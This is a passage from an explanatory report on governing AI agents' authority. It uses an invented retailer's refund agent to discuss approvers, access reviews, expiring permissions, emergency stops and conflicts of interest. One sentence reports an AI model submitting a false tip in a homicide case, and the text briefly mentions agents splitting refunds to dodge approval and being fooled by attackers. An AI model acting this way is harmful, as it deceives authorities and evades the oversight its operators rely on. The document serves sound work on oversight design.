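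A flaw in Microsoft's product shows how much power someone can gain by controlling such a list. ThaiCERT's *Vulnerability in Microsoft Entra Agent ID Could Lead to Privilege Escalation* (2026) explains that an attacker with the role for administering agents could become the owner of accounts unrelated to agents. The attacker could then add a password to one of these accounts and use its permissions, possibly gaining control of the organisation's whole Entra system. The security company Silverfort reported the flaw on 1 March 2026, and Microsoft had fixed it everywhere by 9 April.

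The retailer should therefore treat any change to the approvers, the approval settings or the excluded list as a high-consequence grant. It should also judge each request by the list that was in force when the requester filed it, so that a later edit can't affect the outcome. The retailer must also decide who controls the people who control the list. Sandhu and colleagues considered adding further levels of administrators but thought this unnecessary, and left the administrative roles to the chief security officer. That keeps the system simple but gives one person a lot of power, and at this retailer that person might report to the chief operating officer. Requiring a second person from another reporting line, such as the head of legal, would be safer.

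According to Microsoft's *Enforce policy approval settings for admins*, the company's most powerful administrators have needed a designated approver's consent since August 2024 to assign someone directly to a package if they don't meet the package's approval settings. But an Identity Governance Administrator, one of the two roles covered, can also edit those settings, so the restriction is much stronger if someone else has to approve the edits.

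Approvers may also delegate their decisions. Entra Diff's *Delegate approvals and access reviews in My Access (Preview)* (2026) reports that administrators can let approvers delegate to their manager, to specific groups or to anyone in the company's directory. With the last option, a finance director going on holiday could leave the $500 decision to the deputy head of customer service. The software should run its check on both the listed approver and the person who presses "approve".

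## Reviewing and withdrawing authority

A grant of authority that was right when the retailer made it can be wrong six months later. Suppose the retailer raises the refund agent's limit to $500 for the Christmas rush, when employees can't keep up with complaints. By June employees could easily check every large refund themselves, but the agent will keep the higher limit unless somebody removes it. An access review makes somebody responsible for asking whether the agent still needs the higher limit.

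### One review from start to finish

Suppose the fraud manager reviews the agent's permissions in January.

1. An engineer lists everything the agent can do, using the live systems. The log of approvals isn't enough, because it would leave out a permission that somebody added without asking.
2. The retailer confirms that the fraud manager doesn't gain from the agent's work and has the power to remove permissions.
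3. The fraud manager looks at the evidence for each permission, including who asked for it and why, how often the agent used it, and what went wrong.
4. The fraud manager decides whether to keep, narrow or remove each one, and writes down the reason.
5. An engineer changes the settings.
6. Someone else lists the permissions again and tests the result. If the limit is back at $50, the agent's attempt to refund $60 on a test order should fail.

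A company that skips the test may believe it has removed access that still works. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53) notes that removing a user from a group may not end the user's access until the user next tries to open the resource. An agent in the middle of a long task could therefore keep using a database it had already opened. Where access must end at once, NIST expects organisations to find another way to cut it off. The retailer could end the agent's session and cancel its credentials.

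### What the standards require

One SP 800-53 control requires an organisation to check periodically whether users still need their privileges and to remove any they don't, according to STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*. Open Security Architecture describes another control that requires reviews of whole accounts, including the service accounts that software uses. Each organisation decides how often to do both reviews. NIST is also adapting SP 800-53 to AI systems. It published a concept paper in August 2025 and asked for comments on an outline for predictive AI by February 2026.

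The payment-card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, is more specific about people's accounts. A business that handles card data must review these accounts at least every six months, correct any inappropriate access, and have management confirm that the remaining access is still appropriate. According to myctrl.tools, this became compulsory after 31 March 2025. A separate rule, number 7.2.5.1 in Cloudaware's list of the standard's requirements, covers accounts used by applications and systems. The business uses its own risk analysis to decide how often to review those.

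An AI agent with its own account would probably come under the rule for software. The company would have to review a clerk's access to card payments every six months, but an agent with the same access might go a year without a review if the company's risk analysis allowed it. If the agent used the clerk's login instead, the six-month rule would apply, but the manager would only have to judge whether the clerk's job required the access. None of these requirements stops the head of customer service from reviewing the AI agent used in customer service.

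### How a review turns into a renewal

Interviews for *To authorize or not authorize* (2014) found that access reviews are hard partly because of the number of permissions, their technical complexity, the frequency of reviews, and exceptional cases. To judge a permission properly, a reviewer needs to know the user's job, the user's other access, and how the policy has changed over time. If a company has 300 agents with 20 permissions each, a manager who sets aside four hours to review them all has 2.4 seconds for each of the 6,000 decisions.

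The same work tested whether a better interface would help reviewers. Its 340 participants used either a new one, AuthzMap, or one of two commercial systems. AuthzMap made reviews more efficient in five of seven tasks, but it improved accuracy in only one and reduced it in another. A better interface can therefore save reviewers time without making them much better at finding permissions to remove.

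Usage records help less with agents than with employees. An employee who hasn't opened a system for a year probably doesn't need it, although some jobs come up only once a year. But an agent's frequent use of a system isn't good evidence that it needs the access. The refund agent might read every customer's full order history because it can, when the latest order would be enough. The retailer could test this by running a copy of the agent on past complaints without the full history and checking whether its decisions get worse.

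Reviewers also have a reason to keep permissions they doubt. Suppose removing a permission the agent needs costs the retailer $500 in interrupted work, while leaving an unneeded one in place until the next review carries a 2% chance of a $50,000 loss, or $1,000 on average. The retailer should remove a permission when there is more than a one-in-three chance that the agent doesn't need it (500/(500 + 1,000)).

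A reviewer will hear about every interruption caused by removing a permission, but may never hear about the consequences of leaving one in place. Suppose an interruption costs $500 and leaving an unneeded permission in place costs $1,000. If the reviewer personally bears 10% of the first cost and 0.5% of the second, those shares are $50 and $5. A reviewer who weighs only those shares will remove a permission only when at least 91% sure that the agent doesn't need it. This can happen even if the reviewer gains nothing from the agent's work, so making the reviewer independent isn't enough to fix it.

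Making removals easy to reverse would help. If an engineer could restore a permission within minutes, so that a mistaken removal cost $50 instead of $500, the same reviewer would need to be only 50% sure to act. Quick restoration also gives employees less reason to bypass the controls. *How users bypass access control* examines this problem through the experiences of 118 people at a multinational company.

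### How long an unneeded permission lasts

Suppose each review removes an unneeded permission with probability p. The average number of reviews until removal, E, includes the next review, plus another E if that review fails to remove it:

E = 1 + (1 − p)E, so E = 1/p.

The table applies this to quarterly reviews, with invented probabilities.

| Chance of removal at each review | Average time to removal | Still in place after one year | Still in place after two years |
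|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 reviews, or 2.5 years | 66% | 43% |
| 0.3 | 3.3 reviews, or 10 months | 24% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 2 reviews, or 6 months | 6% | 0.4% |

The retailer could estimate its own figure by adding a few harmless, plainly unneeded permissions, such as access to an empty folder, and counting how many the reviewers remove.

More frequent reviews are a poor substitute for careful ones. If each monthly review catches 10% of unneeded permissions, an unneeded permission stays in place for ten months on average. Quarterly reviews that each catch 30% achieve the same average. But the monthly schedule requires three times as many reviews, and people who see the same list every month may read it less closely.

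The formula is also too optimistic if reviewers keep making the same mistake. Suppose half of the unneeded permissions each have a 20% chance of being removed at each review, but reviewers never remove the other half because their names sound important. The first review still removes 10% of the unneeded permissions on average. After ten reviews, 55% remain, compared with 35% if every permission had the same 10% chance of removal each time.

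### Permissions that expire

Many permissions continue until somebody removes them. The retailer could instead have every permission end on a set date unless somebody renews it, as the proposed 90-day refund grant would. An old permission would then end even if everyone ignored the emails about reviewing it.

Expiry also gives the work to somebody with a reason to do it. The head of customer service will ask to renew a permission the team uses, but probably not a forgotten one. If people renew an unneeded permission with probability r each time it expires, it lasts 1/(1 − r) periods on average. At r = 0.2, a 90-day permission would last less than four months. But if the software has a "renew all" button and r rises to 0.9, the permission lasts ten periods, which is no better than a careless quarterly review. Each renewal should therefore cover one permission and include a record of what the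 agent has used it for.

Renewals take time as well. If the retailer's agents have 300 permissions between them and each lasts 90 days, somebody has to review about 1,200 renewals a year. At ten minutes each, that is 200 hours. If only the 30 most dangerous permissions expired every 90 days and the rest lasted a year, the total would fall to about 390 renewals, or 65 hours.

The team may also forget to renew a permission it needs. An expired permission does less damage if the agent then works under closer supervision instead of stopping. When the $500 limit expires, for example, the agent could return to preparing large refunds for an employee to approve. Customers would wait longer but still get their money.

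Expiry is riskier for an agent that prevents harm, such as one that blocks payments from stolen cards. The retailer shouldn't let that authority lapse just because somebody missed an email. As the expiry date approaches, the software should alert a named person, and then that person's manager, until one of them decides whether to renew the authority.

### Who should review

The finance director who approved the $500 limit knows the agent well, but withdrawing it could look like admitting a mistake. In *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008) studied a similar reluctance among loan officers at a large multinational bank in Argentina. Each officer managed the bank's lending to a group of small and medium-sized companies and, every month, rated each company's ability to repay from 1 (safest) to 5. A poor rating could therefore reflect badly on the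 officer's own work. Under the bank's rotation policy, a company usually got a new officer after about three years.

During an officer's first two years with a company, the officer's ratings became more optimistic than other banks' ratings of the same company and predicted defaults less well. At the end of the second year, companies rated 2 were no more likely to default than those rated 1, after adjusting for the other banks' ratings. At the end of the third year, when a successor was likely to take over, they were 28 percentage points more likely to default. The journal version, *Information and incentives inside the firm* (2010), also concludes that officers reported more accurately when they expected to be rotated.

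Hertzberg and colleagues found the same improvement when the officer stayed, so expecting a successor was enough. Ratings that a computer calculated from the companies' accounts and repayment history showed no similar change in the third year, which makes it unlikely that the companies had become easier to judge.

The effects on the officers' careers may explain why they behaved this way. An officer who downgraded a company in the third year went on to manage 15% fewer companies. The harm to the officer's career was two to four times larger if a successor exposed the bad news. A new officer who downgraded a company within the first six months suffered no such harm. The finance director's successor would likewise find it easier than the director to say that the $500 limit was too high.

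But rotation can also make people careless. *Costs of Job Rotation* (Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri, 2020) studied one-year crop loans at an Indian bank that also moved its officers after about three years. The farmers had no financial records. If a loan went bad after a change of officer, the bank couldn't easily tell whether the first officer had chosen the borrower badly or the second had neglected the loan. Loans made in the last six months of an officer's expected term were 10% more likely to default than earlier ones, and those made in the last month were 22% more likely.

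Towards the end of their terms, the same officers became less willing to lend to people who had already defaulted on a loan from the bank. A successor could easily check for such defaults. So rotation seems to help when the next person can verify what the last one did, and may do harm when they can't.

The retailer could have the fraud manager review the refund limit one year and an internal auditor the next. It should keep the investigators' test results and the reasons for each decision, because the second reviewer couldn't tell from a short handover conversation whether the first had good grounds.

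Microsoft makes an agent's sponsor accountable for access reviews, but the sponsor often belongs to the team that benefits from the agent. The sponsor should explain what the agent needs, and someone else should decide whether it keeps its access. That person may be biased too. Bartsch and Sasse (2012) observe in *Guiding Decisions on Authorization Policies* that decisions about access lean towards business or security depending on who makes them and under what circumstances. A reviewer from the security team should therefore have to consider the harm of removing a permission as well as the risk of keeping it.

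### Events that should reopen a grant

If the retailer replaces the agent's model the day after a quarterly review, the agent's permissions may go unreviewed for three months. Some events should therefore trigger an immediate review of an agent's authority. The table gives a possible rule for each event.

| Event | Assumption that may have failed | What happens until somebody decides again |
|---|---|---|
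| New model version | The test results apply to this model | The refund limit returns to $50 |
| New tool | The approver knew what the agent could do | The tool stays off |
| Changed task | The agent needs its present permissions | Permissions for the old task end |
| Incident | The agent is reliable enough | The agent prepares refunds but can't pay them |
| Departure of the agent's owner | Somebody is answerable for the agent | A deputy takes over for two weeks, after which the limit returns to $50 |

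Suppliers may update their models too often for a full review each time. The retailer could test each new version on the same set of past claims and automatically restore the limit if the new version does as well as the old one, much as in Shajari's scheme. The supplier would also need to agree to announce updates in advance, because otherwise the model could change without the retailer noticing.

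The agent may also need additional authority in the middle of a task. That should require explicit new approval, even if the retailer gave the agent broad permissions when installing it. An agent allowed to read customer records to answer complaints shouldn't start using them to design a marketing campaign.

The team that runs the agent benefits if nobody notices these events, so the retailer should learn of them from another source, such as the personnel system when an owner leaves. Open Security Architecture's *AC-02 Account Management* describes a similar requirement in SP 800-53 that organisations notify account managers within a set time when a user leaves or transfers, or when the user's need for access changes. WithPCI, a guide to the payment-card standard, explains that reviewing software accounts helps to find excess access left after a system's functions change.

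Unusual behaviour should also prompt a review of an agent's authority. NIST SP 800-53 includes monitoring for such behaviour and gives the example of people logging in at odd hours or from unfamiliar places. Those signs would reveal little about an agent that works all night from the same server. A jump from 20 refunds a night to 400 would be a better warning.

### Who may stop an agent

While a reviewer considers those 400 refunds, the agent may pay hundreds more. In October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called for an "emergency brake" on advanced AI (Constantin, 2026, *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*). He said companies should ensure an authorised person can halt a model at any moment, even mid-task. He compared AI models to powerful insiders, who can make mistakes or fall under an attacker's control without being malicious, and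 wanted the controls kept outside the model.

Nadella's call for an "emergency brake" on advanced AI followed a series of incidents in which AI models acted in unintended ways, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Calls for ‘Emergency Brake’ on Advanced AI* (2026). In one, an Anthropic model submitted a false tip in a homicide case. Nadella has a commercial interest here because Microsoft sells software for controlling agents, but the argument for a brake applies whichever company's product is used.

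A company has good reason to let many people stop an agent or reduce its authority, but only a few increase it. Suppose an employee at a retailer notices a strange run of refunds made by an agent. Pausing the agent for two hours would cost $200 in staff time, while letting a real fraud continue for that time would cost $20,000. The employee should pause the agent if the chance of fraud is above 1%. Even if 95 of every 100 pauses were needless, the retailer would spend $20,000 on pauses and avoid $100,000 in losses.

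If 200 employees each paused the agent once a year for no good reason, the pauses would cost the retailer $40,000, as much as the higher limit saves. The retailer could let anyone in customer service or fraud cut the limit to $50, which costs less than stopping the agent completely, and let only perhaps ten trained people shut it down. It should count needless stops and look into repeated ones, but not punish employees for honest mistakes, since an employee who fears blame may wait too long to stop the agent.

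Some agents are also expensive to interrupt. If an agent is moving customer records to a new database, a sudden stop could leave half of them in each place and cost $50,000 to repair. Stopping it to prevent a possible $100,000 loss would make sense only if the chance of that loss were above 50%. Engineers can reduce this cost by having the agent work in small batches and pause after the current one. Whoever stops the agent should also be able to choose an immediate stop, because an agent that is deleting records shouldn't finish its batch.

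Stopping an agent can also increase the danger. If an employee paused the agent that blocks stolen cards, a thief could use them more easily. The retailer should let fewer people order a stop for an agent like that, and employees or a simpler set of rules should take over its work while it is stopped.

The retailer also needs a rule for restarting the agent. If the head of customer service can undo a pause straight away, the pause gives little protection. But if every restart needs the same two approvals as the original grant, employees may hesitate to pause the agent. The retailer could let the fraud manager restart it with a $50 limit after a quick check, and restore the $500 limit after finding out what went wrong. The limit should stay at $50 if nobody decides to raise it.

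A company occasionally needs to widen an agent's authority quickly. SP 800-53 provides for an audited override of access controls in situations such as a threat to human life. Suppose the retailer discovers that a $120 heater can catch fire and wants thousands of customers to return it that day. The manager on duty could let the agent refund that one product for 24 hours without a second approval, and the fraud manager could review the refunds the next morning.

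## Who should approve which grants

Most grants can wait while the retailer chooses who should decide them, unlike the duty manager's emergency refunds. The choice is difficult because the people who know an agent's work best usually gain from widening its authority, and those with nothing to gain may not understand what the agent does.

### Nine possible approvers

The table gives a judgement of each candidate's usual position, but a particular person may differ. For example, a finance director with a bonus for quick refunds would gain as much as the head of customer service.

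| Candidate | Knowledge | Gain from approval | Blame for harm | Power to refuse | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's user | Knows the task, less about shared systems | High | Low outside the user's own work | Full, but little reason to use it | Seconds |
| Line manager | Knows the team's work | High, through the team's targets | Some | Strong | Hours |
| Peer | Good on technical details | Often the same as the user's | Low | Weak | Minutes to hours |
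| Resource owner | Knows the data, money or system | Usually low | High | Strong, if the software enforces it | Days |
| Security team | Knows attacks, less about the business | Low | High | Varies | Days |
| Risk function | Knows how to estimate losses, but needs facts from others | Low | Moderate to high | Varies | Days to weeks |
| Committee | Broad but often shallow | Mixed | Spread thinly | Strong | Weeks |
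| People affected | Know the harm, not the agent | Usually low | Suffer the harm themselves | Usually none | Slow |
| Outside body | Compares many companies, but relies on each for information | Low, unless the company pays it | Varies | Strong only with legal backing | Months |

Users often consider the right things when deciding what an agent may do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, found that their decisions about permissions depended on scope, risk, the task and the environment, and that they cared whether they could undo an action. But how closely they watched an agent depended partly on how much time they had and how tired they were.

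The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), suggests that users shouldn't be able to give an agent more permissions than they have themselves. Under that rule, a clerk who can refund $50 couldn't give an agent a $500 refund limit, but the head of customer service, who can refund $2,000, still could. IMDA also lists department leaders among the people who may define what agents are for and what data they can reach, so a company could follow the guidance and still let the person who benefits from a grant approve it.

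A peer can approve a request quickly but may lack the authority to do so. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes how Salesforce connected NVIDIA's OpenShell to Slack so that a team member can approve an agent's request for more permissions. Clicking to approve changes what the agent can reach, but the parties would have to settle afterwards, under general law, whether the team member had the authority to approve it.

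Security and risk teams have little to gain from giving an agent more authority, but many can't refuse a grant on their own. EY's *autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (2026) reports a poll of 500 senior leaders at large US technology companies. In it, 50% said their AI governance or ethics leaders could independently halt an important project that failed safety rules, while another 42% said halting one required the board or the chief executive.

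A committee's value depends heavily on its voting rule. Suppose one approver passes 20% of bad requests and refuses 10% of good ones, as in the earlier example. Five such approvers, judging independently, would pass almost no bad requests if all had to agree, but they would refuse 41% of good ones (1 − 0.9⁵). If three votes out of five were enough, they would pass about 6% of bad requests and refuse only 1% of good ones. A majority vote makes fewer errors of both kinds than one approver does, but only if the members' errors are independent.

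### An allocation by consequence

No candidate is best for every grant. The allocation below is a proposal based on the incentives and evidence already described, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

When a grant affects only the user's own work, the user gets most of the benefit and suffers most of any loss. The two shares are roughly equal, so the user's interest is close to the company's. If the user can also reverse a mistake, a second opinion wouldn't be worth the time it takes.

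When an agent can access shared data or money, other people bear part of any loss, so the user has less reason to be careful. The resource owner should decide whether to grant that access, because the owner answers for the loss and usually knows what the agent could damage.

The resource owner and an independent approver should both have to agree to a grant if it is hard to undo, or if it could lose outsiders money, compromise their privacy or deprive them of a service they depend on. Reversibility matters because a later reviewer can remove an agent's access to a folder but can't bring back money that has gone to a thief.

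| Grant | Example | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible and confined to the user's own work | A coding agent may edit a developer's private copy of a program for a week | The user |
| Reversible, but reaches shared data or money | An agent may reserve warehouse stock for up to an hour | The resource owner |
| Hard to undo, or affects outsiders | An agent may pay larger refunds or email customers unchecked | The resource owner and an independent approver |

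In all three rows, a beneficiary may ask for the grant and supply evidence, but never decides alone outside the user's own work. If the resource owner is also a beneficiary, someone else who is accountable for the resource must take the owner's place. For example, a warehouse manager with a target for the number of orders agents handle shouldn't decide how much stock those agents may reserve.

Companies already sort agents' work in similar ways. IMDA describes how Dayos, an automation company, scored its own IT support tickets by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically check each step. An agent handles the safest 60% without an engineer. It needs an engineer's approval to act on another 30%, and it doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include changes to permissions. Dayos sorted actions rather than grants, but its example suggests that a company can separate small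 requests from large ones before they arrive.

Some actions are harder to reverse than they look, though. Permission to read confidential data belongs in the bottom row of the table, even if an administrator could cancel it in a minute, because withdrawing someone's access to a file doesn't make that person forget what was in it. Dayos, by contrast, puts access requests in the safest group, as fully reversible. Zheng and colleagues treat an agent's changes to stored code as reversible and its commands to a chemical plant as irreversible. But code changes can also become irreversible if the company's software automatically sends each one to customers.

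A company should classify grants by what they let an agent do, whichever tool it uses. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) applies this idea to a customer-support agent that can issue refunds and credits. Any payout triggers a request for approval, so the agent can't avoid one by splitting a large refund into small pieces. The paper warns that too many requests would spoil the service the agent was meant to improve. A retailer could avoid this by adding up all refunds and credits on an order and requiring approval only when the total passes $50.

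### Two published schemes

*AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026) proposes a method for deciding whether to deploy an agent and what authority to give it. The method requires evidence that the technology works, permission under law, contracts and company policy, and a decision by someone accountable who accepts the remaining risk. None of these can replace another. A refund agent might pass every test and still lack permission to use the merchants' money. Even with that permission, it might lose more than the retailer wants to risk.

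Cuneo and colleagues illustrate this with an invented banking assistant. The bank's payment systems are reliable, but nobody has tested the assistant's connection to them, so the bank authorises engineers to build and evaluate the assistant but not to deploy it. Even after the assistant passes its evaluation, customers would have to approve every payment. Letting it trade investments would need a separate decision, but the bank could narrow the assistant's authority at any time as a precaution.

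Accepting the remaining risk is useful because somebody has to write down the expected loss and agree to it. But the person accountable for a loss may not be independent. The head of customer service could sign for the refund losses and still accept too many of them. The retailer should also say who may sign. *AI-GRACE* is a proposal, and Cuneo and colleagues haven't yet tested whether it improves decisions.

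The FSI Agent Governance Framework (FSI-AgentGov) is an online guide for financial companies that use Microsoft's agents. Its *Zones and Tiers* guide sorts agents into personal, team and enterprise zones. People can create personal agents without approval. A manager or department head approves team agents, and both a committee and the legal department approve enterprise agents.

*Control 2.8*, another page of the guide, sets out five roles for creating, reviewing, approving, deploying and configuring agents. It requires no separation of these roles for personal agents. For a team agent, the creator and approver must be different people, and for an enterprise agent, the creator, reviewer, approver and deployer must all be different. Checks based on user groups may miss software accounts, which can act without belonging to any group, so the page recommends a separate quarterly review of those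 accounts' permissions.

These rules assign tasks to different people, but those people can still have the same interest in the outcome. For example, all four people involved in an enterprise agent could share a bonus for launching it. The manager who approves a team agent probably gains from the team's work. However, *RACI Matrix*, which assigns responsibilities under the guide, puts compliance in charge of the approval process and the chief information security officer in charge of the security review.

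For enterprise agents, the committee includes the agent's business owner and the heads of AI governance, compliance, security and legal. *Agent Promotion Checklist*, the guide's procedure for moving an agent up a zone, asks for every relevant member's approval, so the business owner can't outvote the others. If a company copied the committee but used a majority vote, the business owner would need only two other votes to win. It would be safer for the business owner to present the case and leave before the vote.

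Some increases in authority also don't change an agent's zone. The retailer's agent handles customers' transactions, so it would belong in the enterprise zone even with a $50 limit. Raising the limit to $500 wouldn't move it to a new zone or trigger the checklist. A reviewer would see the increase only if the company treated it as a change that needed approval under its separate change-control process.

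Shariff (2026), in *The Authority Resolution Framework*, comes closer to separating interests. He argues that whoever controls an agent's design and permissions shouldn't be the person who benefits most when nobody examines them. He also proposes a score for how far a company's real decision-making differs from its written rules. Before the company uses the score to set an agent's permissions, a business manager would confirm that the rules are current, an engineer that the records are complete, and a compliance, audit or risk officer that the use is proportionate to the stakes. Shariff hasn't tested the method, but the same division of duties would also work for a grant. For example, the head of customer service can confirm how refunds work without voting on the refund limit.

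### The people an agent affects

Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that permissions should name the people an agent may affect as well as the resources it may use. Access to a shared calendar, for example, doesn't give an agent the authority to cancel a colleague's meeting. At the retailer, permission to "edit orders" could let the agent change anyone's order. Narrowing it to "edit orders placed by the customer who is complaining" would protect other customers' orders.

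Shi and DiFranzo also examined 63 public papers, manuals and other documents about agents. Only four clearly described an independent check of an agent's work, and only one clearly described how someone could challenge an action. The sample wasn't representative, and one person did most of the coding. Companies may also have safeguards they don't publish, but customers can't use a procedure for disputing an agent's decision if they don't know it exists.

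Even an authorised grant can expose people who never agreed to it. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) calls this "asymmetric consent". For example, when one employee connects an agent to a shared Slack workspace, the agent can combine messages and schedules from colleagues who may not know about it. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) raises the question of whose consent should govern when an agent affects bystanders, and suggests that agents acting for several people will need some form of group consent.

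Asking everyone affected is often impossible. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that they can include everyone who receives an agent's email or reads its posts, and that identifying and notifying them all is difficult. The retailer can't ask every future customer about the refund limit, but it can tell customers that an agent decides on refunds, give each decision a reference number, and let them ask an employee to reconsider it.

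The merchants whose goods the retailer sells are easier to consult, and the agent would be spending their money. Cuneo and colleagues treat an affected party's consent as separate from the company's authorisation, so the retailer would need both. But merchants who bear half the fraud losses and get little of the benefit might refuse every increase in the agent's authority. The retailer could offer to repay their losses. It would then bear the full cost of a fraud, so its own cut-off would match the 5% reached earlier by counting everyone's losses.

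### The refund agent, from request to expiry

All the figures in this example are invented. The head of customer service asks to let the refund agent pay up to $500 per order and $10,000 per day for 90 days, and only to the customer who placed the order. About 8,000 claims a year fall between $50 and $500. Each takes an employee 12 minutes, or $5 of paid time, so the change would save $40,000 a year.

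The form includes a question about who would gain from the grant. The head declares a bonus, and the chief operating officer has a target for closing complaints. The engineer who built the agent hopes to lead a larger project if it succeeds. The supplier charges a fee for each refund the agent completes, so the retailer treats the supplier's test results as claims from an interested party. None of these parties may approve the request, but all may comment on it. The finance director, who is responsible for the money, and the fraud manager have nothing to declare.

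The fraud investigators choose 400 past claims at random and run them through a copy of the agent that can't pay anyone. It wrongly accepts eight, or 2%. This result is encouraging but not enough. Shajari points out that evidence from a sandbox is specific to that environment, and that good analysis doesn't show an agent can safely act alone. The past claims also came from people who expected a human to read them.

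The finance director therefore approves a four-week trial with limits of $150 per order and $2,000 per day. The per-order limit is below the retailer's $200 threshold for two approvers, and the daily limit caps total payouts at $56,000. For claims between $150 and $500, the agent records what it would do, but an employee decides without seeing its answer. This gives the retailer evidence of how the agent handles larger claims under real conditions, without risking money on its answers.

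The investigators check 200 of the larger claims. Among 50 claims for electronics, the agent would have paid five that employees rightly refused, mostly because of altered photographs. Among 150 claims for other goods, it would have paid one such claim.

| Goods | Wrongly accepted | Average claim | Expected loss per claim | Saving per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronics | 5 of 50 (10%) | $350 | $35.00 | $5 |
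| Other goods | 1 of 150 (0.7%) | $250 | $1.67 | $5 |

The finance director and the fraud manager write down their opinions before they talk. Both would refuse the original request but accept one that excludes electronics. The head files the narrower request, and both approve it. An engineer confirms that the software applies the limit to the whole order and recognises electronics correctly. Narrowing the request resembles the approach in *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), which gives an agent more autonomy one skill at a time, and only with evidence of competence and a recorded human authorisation.

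The finance director also signs a statement accepting about $10,000 a year in wrong refunds in exchange for savings of about $30,000. That estimate could easily be wrong. For other goods, the saving disappears if the agent wrongly accepts more than 2% of claims ($5/$250). An agent with a true error rate of 2% would have about a 20% chance of making at most one mistake in 150 claims.

The investigators therefore keep checking a random sample. The fraud manager reviews the results after 30 days, as the FSI checklist recommends for newly promoted enterprise agents. On day 90 the limit returns to $50 unless the finance director and the fraud manager renew it. Anyone in customer service or fraud can lower it sooner. Similarly, in *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that include AI, an agent needs three to eight successful work cycles to move up a level, while any team member can move it down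 without approval.

### What approval costs

Suppose the retailer receives 200 requests a year and sends them all to a committee of five, whose members each spend two hours on every request. This takes 2,000 hours, roughly one employee's working year. If the committee reviews only the 20 most serious requests and one approver spends half an hour on each of the other 180, the total falls to 290 hours.

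At $100 an hour, the change saves $171,000, or $950 for each of the 180 smaller requests. The full committee would be worth its cost on those requests only if it prevented, on average, over $950 more in losses per request than a single approver would. If it stopped one more bad grant in every 50 requests, each of those grants would need to cost at least $47,500. At that rate, a reversible grant that can cause at most $5,000 in losses doesn't justify committee review.

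The retailer could save more time by sending the 20 serious requests to a resource owner and an independent approver instead of the committee. If each of them spent two hours per request, the yearly total would fall to 170 hours. But gathering evidence may take longer than making the decision. If the investigators spent ten hours testing the agent for each serious request, the total would rise to 370 hours. The retailer should do this testing before adding more approvers, because having more people read an unreliable risk estimate doesn't make it more reliable.

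Sorting creates a risk that a requester could describe a serious grant as a small one. Suppose five of the 180 smaller requests belong with the serious ones. If someone outside the requesting teams spends an hour checking each of 18 requests chosen at random, they have about a 41% chance of finding at least one of the five. These checks won't reliably find all five, but a manager who knows about them has more reason to describe a request honestly.

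Waiting also costs money. If the new refund limit would save $40,000 a year, a six-week delay would lose about $4,600. *Zones and Tiers* estimates that setting up a personal agent takes one to two days, a team agent one to two weeks and an enterprise agent three to six weeks, including technical work and training. The retailer could approve a small trial within a week and use it to gather evidence for the larger decision.

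### Four hard cases

Separating the requester from the approver may be impossible in a firm of two people. Suppose Ana and Ben each own half of a small online shop, and Ana wants its agent to pay larger refunds. Each gets half of the savings and bears half of the losses, so neither has much reason to approve a grant that would harm the shop. Ben's review can still catch mistakes. The shop can compensate for its small size by keeping the agent's money in a separate, low-balance account, waiting a day before any increase takes effect, and paying an outside accountant to check the refunds each month. If Ana were instead an employee paid for each complaint she closed, Ben should decide.

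The right approver may be unavailable at night. IMDA recommends denying an action by default when human supervisors are unreachable, and this works for most requests, such as a higher refund limit, because they can wait until morning. But suppose the retailer's payment provider fails at 2 a.m., and the agent that maintains the website needs permission to switch to a backup. Waiting until 8 a.m. would lose the retailer $30,000 in orders. The resource owner could write an emergency grant in advance that permits only this switch and expires at 8 a.m. An on-duty engineer from another team could activate it after confirming the failure without relying on the agent, which an attacker might have fooled. The resource owner and an independent approver would review the decision the next day. If one team regularly uses emergency grants, either normal approval is too slow or the team is using the grants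 to avoid it.

A chief executive is the hardest beneficiary to control. Suppose the retailer's chief executive will receive shares if agents handle 80% of complaints by December. Everyone who might approve the necessary grants, including the finance director, works for the chief executive. A safety team that needs the chief executive's help to stop a project is relying on the person with the conflict of interest.

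PagerDuty, which sells software for managing IT operations, reports that 81% of people in its 2026 survey of unapproved AI use believed their company applied its AI rules differently to leaders. The survey doesn't show whether companies actually do this, but a junior approver who believes it may expect trouble for refusing a leader. Shariff suggests a board risk committee, internal audit or an outside firm as an independent overseer. At the retailer, board members who aren't employees and don't share the target should decide, using evidence from an internal auditor whose pay and job the chief executive doesn't control. A company without such a board could hold back the bonus until an outside firm has checked that faster complaint handling hasn't increased wrong refunds.

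A risk team that refuses everything can do as much damage as a careless manager, though less visibly. A team that refuses 38 of 40 requests may have received bad requests, or it may fear blame for approving anything. The FSI checklist requires reviewers who deny a promotion to document specific concerns, and then calls for a plan to fix them, with a named person and a deadline. A security officer who rejected the refund limit as "too risky" would have to explain why, for example that the agent accepts altered photographs, which an engineer could try to fix.

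The company should also record what it loses from each refusal and judge the team on good grants it blocked as well as bad ones it approved. It could test the team's judgement by giving a random quarter of the refused requests a short trial with a very low limit, leaving out any that could cause serious or irreversible harm. If nine of ten trials went well under close checking, the team would probably be too cautious about small grants, though the result would be weaker evidence about large ones. Requesters should be able to appeal to someone who neither gains from the grant nor works in the risk team. A quota of approvals, like the implicit one at Berg's bank, would be a cruder way to limit excessive caution.

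### Slow approval and unapproved agents

Employees who wait too long for approval may use an AI system without permission, so strict rules could leave a company with less control than before. Unapproved use is common. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a 2025 study of 48,000 people in which 44% admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies. Leaders in the EY poll reported that 52% of department-level AI projects had no formal approval or oversight.

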